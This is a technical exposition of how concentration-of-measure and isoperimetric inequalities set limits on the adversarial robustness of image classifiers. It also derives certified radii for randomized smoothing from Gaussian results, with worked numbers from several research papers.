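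Correlation between pixels can therefore remove most of the effect. Suppose that 3,072 pixel values each have a standard deviation of 0.25. If they vary independently, an expansion of 0.5 is two standard deviations and raises a set's probability from 1% to at least 37%. If they rise and fall almost exactly together, the standard deviation along their shared direction is about 0.25 × √3,072, or 13.9. The same expansion then raises the probability of the slowest-growing set from 1% to only 1.1%.

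### The sphere and the cube

For a uniform distribution on the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, give a particularly simple bound. If n is at least 3 and A covers at least half the sphere, then

P(A_ε) ≥ 1 − ½ e^(−nε²/2)

Here ε is measured along the surface of the sphere. The bound also holds for straight-line distances, because they are shorter. With n = 784, expanding any half of the sphere by 0.1 covers at least 99% of the sphere. With n = 3,072, the same expansion misses at most about one ten-millionth of the sphere.

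The dimension appears in this formula because the sphere's radius is fixed at 1. On a sphere of radius √n, the same bound becomes 1 − ½ e^(−ε²/2), which also holds for the standard Gaussian. Klartag describes one consequence, that most of a high-dimensional unit sphere lies within roughly 1/√n of any given equator.

The unit cube contains every possible image whose n pixel values run from 0 to 1. A uniform distribution on it chooses each value independently, which produces pictures like the static on an old television. The cube satisfies

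P(A_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + √(2π) × ε)

The factor √(2π), about 2.51, comes from comparing a single pixel with a single Gaussian number. Any set of pixel values with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 has at least one edge inside the interval, so expanding it by a tiny ε adds at least ε to its probability. Half-lines grow slowest on the Gaussian line. Because the bell curve is never higher than 1/√(2π), expanding a half-line by ε adds at most about ε/√(2π). Sets on the interval therefore grow at least √(2π) times as fast as the Gaussian minimum for the same probability. A theorem of Barthe and Maurey, which Latała reviews, implies that the same factor holds for any number of independent coordinates.

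So the cube is at least as concentrated as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.40. If a set has probability 1%, expanding it by ε = 1 raises its probability to at least 57%, and expanding it by ε = 2 raises it to at least 99.6%. For comparison, Klartag calculates that two random points in the cube are typically √(n/6) apart, which is 23 for n = 3,072 and 158 for n = 150,528. The bound can be nearly exact. For example, if the cube is cut in half parallel to a face, expanding one half by 0.1 raises its probability to 60%, and the bound guarantees 59.9%.

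### The concentration function

The concentration function puts all these results in one form. For a given distribution and norm, h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set with probability at least α can have:

h(α, ε) = inf { P(A_ε) : P(A) ≥ α }

Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound, used because there may be no single set that attains the minimum. Prescott and colleagues define h this way so that α can stand for a classifier's error rate. Older mathematical work, including Ledoux's notes, usually fixes α at one half and uses the probability left outside the expansion, 1 − h(½, ε). For the standard Gaussian in the ℓ2 norm, h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε).

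A distribution shows concentration of measure when h(α, ε) is close to 1 even though α is not very small and ε is far less than the distance between typical points. This is a looser property than isoperimetry because it requires only a good lower bound on how fast sets grow, while an isoperimetric theorem identifies the slowest-growing sets. Ledoux points out that such bounds are available for many distributions whose slowest-growing sets are unknown.

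Results for α = ½ also apply to smaller sets, but require a longer distance. Suppose that expanding any set of probability at least ½ by r gives a set of probability more than 99%, and let A be a set of probability 1%. If the r-expansion of A had probability below ½, the set B of points outside it would have probability above ½, so the r-expansion of B would have probability more than 99%. But every point of B is more than r away from A, so the r-expansion of B misses A and has probability at most 99%, a contradiction. The r-expansion of A therefore has probability at least ½, and expanding it by r again raises the probability above 99%.

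### Steady functions are nearly constant

Concentration has an equivalent form that deals with functions instead of sets. Let f have Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, and let M be its median under the standard Gaussian. Then

P(|f − M| ≥ t) ≤ e^(−t²/(2L²))

With L = 1, f is within 3 of its median on at least 98.9% of the space, in any dimension. Two typical points in 150,528 dimensions are 549 apart, so the Lipschitz condition alone would allow f to differ by up to 549 between them. By concentration, such large differences are extremely rare. On the sphere of radius 1, the exponent gains a factor of n.

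Aubrun and colleagues give a short proof that the set and function forms are equivalent. To derive the function form from the set form, let A be the set where f is at most its median M, which has probability at least ½. Moving a distance ε from A can raise f by at most Lε, so f can exceed M + Lε only outside A_ε. By concentration, that region has small probability, and the same argument applied to −f covers values far below the median. To derive the set form from the function form, take any set A of probability at least ½ and let f(x) be the distance from x to A. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and median 0, and it exceeds ε exactly at the points outside the closed ε-expansion of A. If f is rarely far above its median, few points are far from A.

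The length of a vector is a simple example. Moving a point changes its length by at most the distance moved, so L = 1. The median length is about √n, so for n = 150,528, at least 98.9% of draws have a length between about 385 and 391. Almost all the probability therefore lies in a thin shell far from the mean, even though the bell curve for each coordinate peaks at zero. The average of the n coordinates changes far more slowly, with L = 1/√n. By the same bound, at least 98.9% of draws have an average within 0.008 of zero.

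### High dimension is not enough

Consider a distribution over colour images with 3,072 values each. An image is equally likely to start as dark grey, with every value at 0.3, or light grey, with every value at 0.7. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is then added to each value. Nearly every image lies within 0.6 of the centre of its own cluster, and the two centres are 0.4 × √3,072, or about 22, apart.

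Let A be the ball of radius 0.6 around the dark centre, which holds almost exactly half the probability. Expanding A by 20 adds practically nothing, because the expanded set still doesn't reach the light images. On a standard Gaussian, expanding a set of probability one half by only 4 raises its probability to more than 99.99%. The Lipschitz form of concentration also fails, because the distance from the dark centre has Lipschitz constant 1, yet this distance is about 0.6 for half the images and about 22 for the other half.

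Klartag names independence and convexity as two sources of concentration, and this distribution has neither. Its pixels are strongly dependent, since any one pixel almost always shows whether the whole image is dark or light. It is not convex, because images halfway between the two clusters have almost no probability.

Each cluster is still highly concentrated on its own. If a set holds 2% of the dark images, and so 1% of the whole distribution, expanding it by only 0.05 makes it cover at least 99.8% of the dark images. Its total probability then stays at about half until the expansion is large enough to reach the light cluster.

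More clusters make the failure worse. Suppose 100 base images are drawn at random from the unit cube, each surrounded by the same faint noise. The base images will typically be about 23 apart, and one whole cluster has a probability of about 1%. Expanding that cluster by 20 doesn't reach the others, so the probability stays at about 1%.

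## Limits that hold for every classifier

A limit on every classifier follows from isoperimetry in one short step. Let E be a classifier's error region and α its probability, which is simply the ordinary error rate. The inputs at risk are those within ε of E, so they make up the ε-expansion E_ε, and in terms of the concentration function h,

error-region risk = P(E_ε) ≥ h(α, ε)

The right-hand side depends only on the data, the norm, the budget and α, so it is the same for a linear rule, a large trained network and any future design. For standard Gaussian data, at least half the inputs lie within ℓ2 distance 2.33 of an error if the error rate is 1%, and within 4.75 if it is one in a million.

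This argument does not apply to a perfect classifier, because its error region is empty. The argument also requires a distribution with a known bound on h, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs. Researchers have therefore studied substitutes for real images, and some have redefined risk so that the limits apply to perfect classifiers too.

### Two spheres, one inside the other

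Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse fully. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it came from. A rule based on the point's distance from the centre classifies every input correctly.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with PGD, rescaling the point after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

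The isoperimetric inequality on the sphere explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Among error regions of a given probability, a cap is the one that lies farthest from a random point on average. One coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap of probability α begins at a height of about −Φ⁻¹(α)/√n above the equator. A random point has an average height of zero. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

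−Φ⁻¹(α)/√n

In 500 dimensions, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three designs and five sizes of training set, with four random initialisations for each combination. At several points during training, they estimated each network's error rate from a million samples and its average distance to an error by running PGD from 100 points. All the measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. A few were slightly above it, which can happen because the estimates are noisy and PGD does not always find the nearest error. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters showed the same relationship between error rate and distance as a network with one hidden layer. On this problem, the average distance to an error was already almost as large as geometry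 permits, so only a lower error rate could have made the networks much more robust.

The theorem uses the error-region definition, assumes that the data are uniform on the sphere, and covers every classifier that makes some errors there. One of the three designs, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, all 500 ended up in that range and the network had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, well over half of the coefficients fell outside the range, yet the network made no errors in 20 million tests. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the network in effect averages the coefficients and their faults cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point along the axis with the worst coefficient.

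Some other methods also do well on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes one that, according to its analysis, makes almost no errors on natural or adversarial inputs, even with a modest training set. Copying the label of the nearest training point fails because a point on the outer sphere is typically at a distance of 1.84 from other points on that sphere but only 1.64 from points on the inner one.

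Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a similar theorem could explain adversarial examples on MNIST. They constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the digits but lies 6.59 away from a digit on average. Because this half-space exists, no theorem that uses only the error rate can prove that a 99% accurate classifier's errors are closer than 6.59 on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, about a fifth as far, so their closeness must have a cause other than isoperimetry.

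### From spheres to any concentrated distribution

The sphere is not essential to the argument. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version for every distribution and every measure of distance. Write c(b) for 1 − h(½, b), the largest share that the b-expansion of any half of the space can leave uncovered. Their theorem has two parts:

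- if α > c(b₁), a budget of b₁ gives an adversarial risk above one half;
- if also γ ≥ c(b₂), a budget of b₁ + b₂ gives an adversarial risk of at least 1 − γ.

The proof is the two-stage expansion from the previous section. The theorem uses the error-region definition and applies to every classifier whose error rate is at least α.

For many standard distributions in n dimensions, c(b) is at most k₁e^(−k₂nb²), where k₁ and k₂ are constants. Mathematicians call such a sequence of distributions a normal Lévy family. The theorem then gives an adversarial risk of at least 1 − γ for any budget above

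( √ln(k₁/α) + √ln(k₁/γ) ) / √(k₂n)

On the unit sphere, both constants can be ½. In 500 dimensions, a classifier with a 1% error rate then has an adversarial risk of at least 99% at a budget of 0.25. The exact isoperimetric inequality gives the same lower bound at a budget of about 0.21. The general theorem is slightly less precise but covers many more cases.

One such case concerns an attacker who may change a limited number of pixel values by any amount. Suppose the n values are independent, with any distributions. An inequality due to Michel Talagrand then implies that the probability that an attacker who changes at most b values cannot reach the error region is at most e^(−b²/n)/α. For a classifier with a 1% error rate on 784 values, changing 85 of them is enough to cause an error on at least 99% of inputs. With 150,528 values, changing 1,178 is enough, less than 1% of them. However,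 neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so these figures do not apply to real images.

The theorem shows only that adversarial examples exist, and finding them might in principle take an attacker too long. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) rules this out for data with independent coordinates by giving attacks that run in time polynomial in n.

### Perfect classifiers on the unit cube

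In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a limit that applies even to classifiers that never err. They use the corrupted-instance definition, under which a change to a correctly classified input succeeds whenever it alters the prediction. They call an input safe if no change within ε succeeds.

Their assumption about the data is a cap on density. Inputs lie in the unit cube, and U is the peak density of the class in question, relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. If a class is spread evenly over a share v of the cube, U equals 1/v. The proof concerns a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half the cube, which is true of every class except possibly one:

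1. The region with any other label has a volume of at least one half.
2. By the inequality for the cube, the ε-expansion of that region has a volume of at least Φ(√(2π) × ε).
3. A safe input must lie outside this expansion. The safe region therefore has a volume of at most 1 − Φ(√(2π) × ε), which is less than e^(−πε²)/(2πε).
4. The density of the class is at most U, so the safe region holds at most U times that much of its probability.

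A random input from the class is therefore misclassified or open to attack with probability at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

The paper prints the exponent as −2πε², but its own inequality for the cube supports only −πε². With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%.

When U = 1, the class fills the whole cube evenly, so no classifier could distinguish it from a second class that did the same. For two separate classes that each fill half the cube, U is 2, and the bound at ε = 1 is still 98.6%. A perfect classifier exists for this problem, but nearly all its inputs are unsafe. Its error-region risk is zero because each successful attack also changes the true label.

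The bound weakens quickly as U grows. It gives no information once U exceeds 2πε × e^(πε²):

| ℓ2 budget ε | Largest U for which the bound is above zero |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 145 |
| 2 | 3.6 million |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10¹³ |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the bound does not constrain a class that fills less than about a seventh of the cube. A class of recognisable pictures fills far less than that, because most points in the cube look like static. Later evidence also indicates that U is very large for real images.

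A large U can make real robustness possible. Consider "dark" images of 784 pixels, each drawn independently between 0 and 0.5, and "light" images with each pixel between 0.5 and 1. Every pixel uses half its range, so U is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, and the bound is empty until ε reaches 13. A classifier that checks whether the average brightness is above 0.5 is perfect here. To change its answer for a typical dark image, an attacker must raise every pixel by about 0.25, which is an ℓ2 change of 7. Each class is localized, meaning that almost all its probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. (Shafahi and colleagues call such classes "concentrated", but this is a different property from concentration of measure.)

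The formula also holds for the ℓ∞ norm, but ℓ∞ budgets are far below 1. At a budget of 8/255, the bound gives no information even for U = 1. A better proof would not strengthen it much, because if a flat cut parallel to a face divides the cube in half, expanding one half by 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm raises its volume only from 50% to 53%.

### Enlarging MNIST by copying pixels

Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged MNIST digits to test whether higher-resolution images are harder to defend. The cube bound might seem to imply this, since a larger n allows longer changes while the bound at a given ε stays the same. To enlarge the digits, they replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, so b = 2 turns a 28 × 28 digit into a 56 × 56 one with the same content.

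They proved that the enlargement multiplies the fundamental limit by exactly b. Suppose every classifier of small digits is open to attack on a share p of a class within an ℓ2 budget of ε. A classifier of large digits can also label small ones if their pixels are first copied to enlarge them. Copying turns a change of length ε into one of length bε, so the large classifier must be open to attack on the same share within bε. Conversely, a classifier of small digits can label large ones by averaging each block. Averaging shrinks a change of length bε to at most ε, so the larger format is no easier to attack. The length of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the limit stays the same relative to the image's length. In the cube bound, the growth of U cancels the effect of the larger budget.

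Adversarially trained networks followed this rule. Their curve of attack success against budget was twice as wide at 56 × 56 pixels as at 28 × 28, and twice as wide again at 112 × 112. Networks with ordinary training did not follow it and became much easier to fool as the digits grew. Their extra weakness therefore came from their training, not from a limit set by the number of pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained networks were close to the limit, partly because the networks' accuracy collapsed at a critical budget, as the theory predicts. The evidence for this closeness is weaker, because the curves come from attacks on particular networks, and a training method that fell short of the limit by the same factor at every size would produce the same pattern.

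Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values each, with 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attributed part of the difference to a lower U for photographs, which vary more than digits. But they did not measure U, and photographs are also harder to classify, so the comparison mainly shows that the number of values does not explain the difference.

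### Carrying the Gaussian inequality through an image generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to data that look like photographs. It uses an image generator, a network g that turns a list z of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. If the numbers are independent standard Gaussians, the exact inequality holds for the latent vectors, whatever the pictures look like.

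Fawzi and colleagues assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, it has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving the latent vector by r moves the picture by at most L × r. Any classifier of pictures also divides up the latent space, because each z leads to a picture and so to a label. Let pᵢ be the share of pictures that get label i, and let aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). The latent vectors with other labels have probability Φ(aᵢ), and expanding that set by r raises its probability to at least Φ(aᵢ + r). So a share of at least Φ(aᵢ + r) − Φ(aᵢ) of all latent vectors have label i and lie within r of a different label. Setting r = η/L and adding up the labels gives

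share of pictures whose label can change within η ≥ Σᵢ [ Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ) ]

The bound rises with the number of labels, because more labels mean more boundaries:

| η/L | Two equally common labels | Ten equally common labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 63% |
| 1 | 68% | 89% |
| 2 | 95% | 99.5% |

The theorem defines risk as prediction change and covers every classifier, perfect or not. For two equally common labels, the bound is exact if distances between images are exactly L times their latent distances and the boundary between the labels is flat in the latent space. Classifiers that cut the latent space into many separate pieces are much less robust.

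The changed picture in this proof is always another output of the generator. An unrestricted attacker can make any change, so it never needs a larger one than a restricted attacker does. Fawzi and colleagues showed that this advantage can be limited by modifying any classifier to first replace its input with the closest picture the generator can produce. The modified classifier gives generated pictures the same labels as before, and an unrestricted attacker needs at least half the distance that a restricted one needed against the original.

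A similar argument shows that one change can fool two classifiers at once. If the classifiers disagree on 5% of pictures and neither assigns any one label to more than 45% of them, a single change of length 2L alters both predictions for at least 73% of pictures. This may explain why attacks designed against one network often work on another.

### The generator bounds beside real networks

Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 latent numbers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and compared the limits with the results of attacks on several networks. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of pictures change label, as a percentage of the average length of a latent vector or picture.

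| | Error rate | Change to latent vector | Change to another generated picture | Any change to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: limit for all classifiers** | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| LeNet (two layers) | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| **CIFAR-10: limit for all classifiers** | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
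| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The latent limit of 1.6% follows from the formula. With ten equally common labels, the bound reaches 25% at r = 0.158, which is about 1.6% of a latent vector's typical length of 10.

By this measure, the networks are within a factor of about two to six of the limit in the latent space, but much further from it in picture space. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, an unrestricted attack needed a change of only 0.2%, one-fiftieth of the limit. All these measurements come from attacks, so the true distances may be even shorter. Some of the gap probably comes from the limit itself, because L describes the generator where it is steepest. If the generator is flatter in most places, other labels are closer than the bound implies. Fawzi and colleagues also estimated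 the smoothness from samples, so the picture-space limits are estimates rather than proven.

### What depends on the generator

These limits apply to generated pictures, and they extend to real photographs only to the extent that the generator's distribution resembles the real one. Fawzi and colleagues measured the resemblance by the 1-Wasserstein distance δ, the smallest average distance that real pictures must be moved to turn their distribution into the generated one. They proved that the average change needed to alter a real picture's label exceeds the bound for generated pictures by at most δ. The proof pairs each real picture with a generated one, at an average distance of δ. Moving from the real picture to its partner either changes the label or leaves the attacker at a generated picture, where the original theorem applies. The result is useful only if δ is small compared with the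 limit, which for CIFAR-10 means well under a tenth of the length of a picture. A generator can make convincing pictures without meeting that standard, for instance if it omits some kinds of picture.

The theorem assumes a smooth generator and covers any rule for labelling the pictures it produces, including a person's judgement. If natural images came from such a generator with a great many latent numbers, tiny changes would fool people too. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if human vision is robust to small changes, no such generator can describe natural images. With 100 latent numbers, the limits are loose enough to be compatible with robust human vision.

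One way to relax the smoothness assumption is to give each class its own generator, as conditional generators do. Pictures of cats then need not change gradually into pictures of dogs, and a perfect classifier may be robust. The Gaussian inequality still applies within each class. If a classifier mislabels a share α of the cats and the cat generator has Lipschitz constant L, then at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + η/L) of the cats lie within η of a mislabelled cat. This bound uses the error-region definition and covers only classifiers that make errors.

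Zhang, Chen, Gu and Evans (2020) followed this route in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. They estimated the resulting limits for two image benchmarks under ℓ2 changes. As with the earlier generators, the limits were far above the robustness of the best networks of the time, and they hold for real images only if the conditional generators capture the real distribution.

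### Two Gaussian classes, where the best classifier is known

Isoperimetry gives the exact optimum in one case. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. It uses the corrupted-instance definition with an ℓ2 budget of ε, and the result covers every classifier.

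The proof replaces an arbitrary classifier with a linear one that is at least as good. The original classifier wrongly rejects the μ class in some region. By the Gaussian inequality, a half-space with the same probability under that class grows no faster than this region when both are expanded, and its boundary can be perpendicular to the line between the means. The same step gives a half-space for errors on the other class. The two half-spaces together cover the whole space by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests. The lemma implies that the half-space on the far side from μ captures at least as much of the −μ class as any region with the same error on the μ class. Trimming the overlap leaves a single flat boundary, with no more risk than the original classifier for either class.

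Against a flat boundary, the attacker's best move is to push each input straight towards it by ε. This has the same effect as moving both means towards each other by ε. If the classes are equally common, the boundary belongs halfway between them, and the lowest possible adversarial risk is

Φ(ε − ‖μ‖)

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. For ‖μ‖ = 3, the highest possible robust accuracy is 99.9% at ε = 0, 97.7% at ε = 1 and 84.1% at ε = 2. At ε = 3 it is 50%, no better than guessing.

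The dimension n does not appear in the formula, and a high dimension can even help. Suppose that 3,072 pixel values each have a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the class means are only 0.05 above and below the midpoint for every pixel. The distance from the midpoint to each mean is 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8, or 11 standard deviations, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is only two standard deviations. Each class is as concentrated as a Gaussian can be, so the error region grows rapidly, but the best classifier's error rate is so small to begin with that its adversarial risk is still negligible.

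When the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Dobriban and colleagues showed that this fails when one class is rarer. In their example, ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and the μ class makes up 20% of the data. By their formulas, the most accurate classifier has an error rate of 11.2% and an adversarial risk of 20.8%. The most robust classifier moves the boundary further into the rare class, which raises the error rate to 13.7% but lowers the adversarial risk to 18.6%. No classifier achieves both minima, regardless of network size or the amount of training data.

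### Random convolutional networks

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. Its theorem concerns a single fixed input and a network with random weights, as before training. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of its input, and here each position holds a list of d numbers.

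Daniely applies isoperimetry to the set of rotated copies of the input, not directly to the data or the weights. Each copy comes from applying one d-dimensional rotation to every position in the list. Rotations satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, so any sizeable share of the copies expands to cover nearly all of them. Rotating the random weights does not change their distribution, so feeding a fixed input to a random network is equivalent to feeding a randomly rotated input to a network already drawn.

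Suppose the network's output is positive on half the rotated copies and negative on the other half. Expanding each half a short distance covers almost all the copies, so a randomly rotated copy almost always has both signs nearby. The split is exactly even if d is even and each unit's response is an odd function, meaning it changes sign when its input does. For the more common ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, Daniely proved that each sign very probably covers at least a fraction 1/log d of the copies. This weaker balance is enough for the same conclusion in networks of fixed depth if d and the number of channels in each layer are large enough.

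Risk here means a change in the sign of the output, a form of prediction change. With odd responses, the sign can change within a distance of τ/√(d − 2) times the length of the input, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32) over the weights. For a probability of 99%, τ must be 13, which gives a distance of about 3.4% of a photograph's length if the network's first layer reads all 150,528 values as one list. A layer that reads a colour photograph pixel by pixel has only three numbers at each position, too few for the theorem to give a useful distance. Training also makes the weights favour some directions over others, which breaks the symmetry that the proof relies on, so the result does not extend to networks in use.

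## Certificates for single images from Gaussian noise

The limits in the previous section require a known data distribution, but the distribution of real photographs is unknown. Randomized smoothing instead uses a distribution that the defender creates by adding Gaussian noise to each image before classifying it. The noisy copies of an image x follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x, so exact results about Gaussians apply to any image. These results lead to a guarantee for that image instead of a limit on all classifiers.

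Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first such guarantee, and Li and colleagues improved it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave the largest safe distance that can be proved from the information the method uses.

### From a vote to a safe distance

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and runs f on the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f would give most often over all possible noisy copies. Let p be that label's share of the votes. If p is above one half, g returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

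R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. The radius grows slowly as the vote approaches unanimity:

| Winner's share p | R in units of σ | R for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 1.55 |

If the runner-up's share of the votes, q, is known, the radius increases to (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With p = 60% and q = 10%, this is 0.77σ. The simpler formula gives only 0.25σ because it assumes the worst case, in which all the other votes go to the runner-up.

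The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has a typical length of 194, while the certificate covers changes of length about 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small deliberate ones.

The theorem holds for any f, but p is high only if f recognises noisy images reliably. Clean photographs give a network no examples of such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training. At each step they searched for a small change to the image that lowered the correct label's average probability over many noisy copies, then trained f on noisy copies of the changed image. The certificate's formula stayed the same, but the better base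 classifier labelled a larger share of noisy copies correctly. On CIFAR-10, the share of test images certified at a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%.

Larger images tolerate more noise. Shrinking a 224 × 224 photograph to 56 × 56 by averaging 4 × 4 blocks reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter of its original value. A defender can therefore add about four times as much noise to the larger image, and certify a radius about four times as large, without hiding more of its content. Shafahi and colleagues found the same scaling for the limits on enlarged digits.

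### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius R computed from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

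Step 2 needs new copies because a label chosen for its high share in one sample tends to have an inflated share in that sample.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the chosen label, the lower bound on p is 0.989, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.145 instead of 1.163. If 99 of 100 copies got the label, the bound would be 0.911 and the radius 0.67.

Even if all N copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/N), which is 0.99993 for N = 100,000. With that many samples, the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, or 1.91 for σ = 0.5, even if f gives every possible image the same label. This cap rises slowly with N. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. The cap explains why Cohen and colleagues' plots of certified accuracy against radius fall gradually and then drop abruptly to zero.

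### The worst case is a flat boundary

In their proof, Cohen and colleagues find the base classifier whose vote an attacker could overturn most easily. If the attacker adds a change δ of length ‖δ‖ to the image x, the noisy copies are centred on x + δ instead of x. Let A be the region where f gives the winning label. A has probability p under the original noise, and the proof requires the smallest probability A can have under the shifted noise.

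1. At each point, compare the density of the moved noise with that of the original noise. The ratio depends only on the point's position along the direction of δ, and it rises in that direction.
2. Let H be the half-space that contains the points with the lowest ratios and has probability p under the original noise. Its boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
3. Any other region with probability p must leave out part of H and include an equally probable part of the space outside it. The ratio is higher outside H, so this exchange can only raise the region's probability under the moved noise. H is therefore the worst case.
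4. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary of H by ‖δ‖. The winning label keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Steps 1 to 3 are a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the result on statistical tests that Dobriban and colleagues used for two Gaussian classes. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the winner keeps at least 91% of the votes after a change of length 0.5 and at least 63% after a change of length 1.

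No larger radius can be certified without more information about f, because f might have the same boundary as H. For a two-label classifier with a flat boundary, smoothing changes no labels, and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true safe distance. For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers, the noise has σ = 1, and the base classifier returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A gets 54% of the votes, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. Moving x in either direction gives A more votes, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and the true safe distance is infinite.

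### The same radius from a Lipschitz constant

Salman and colleagues gave a shorter proof based on how fast the vote can change. They showed that if P(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that get a particular label, then Φ⁻¹(P(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier.

Suppose σ = 1, and let φ be the standard normal density. The slope of P in a given direction is the average, over all noisy copies, of the noise's component in that direction, counting copies with other labels as zero. If P(x) = p, this average is largest when the copies with the label are exactly those with the largest components, which again form a half-space. The slope of P is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Since the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the slope of Φ⁻¹(P(x)) is at most 1. For other values of σ, the bound is 1/σ.

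The label keeps its majority as long as Φ⁻¹(P) is positive. This value starts at Φ⁻¹(p) and falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the safe distance is σΦ⁻¹(p). This distance is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, as in the certificates described at the start, but here the constant is known in advance for any network.

The transformation Φ⁻¹ makes the certified radius larger. The share P can change at a rate of up to 0.40/σ when the vote is evenly split, but only 0.027/σ when the winner has 99%. A single constant that bounds P's rate of change must cover the steepest case. Salman and colleagues' simpler lemma uses such a constant and never certifies a radius above 0.63σ. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, it gives 0.31, while the bound using Φ⁻¹ gives 1.16.

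### Shifted sets and expanded sets

Half-spaces are also the extreme case in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, but the smoothing certificate does not follow from it. The inequality gives a lower bound on the probability a set gains when it expands. The certificate needs an upper bound on the probability that the region with the wrong labels gains when the noise shifts by δ, which is equivalent to shifting the region by −δ.

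For a set A with probability α under the noise, and a shift of length ε, the two results fit together as

P(A shifted by ε) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ) ≤ P(A_ε)

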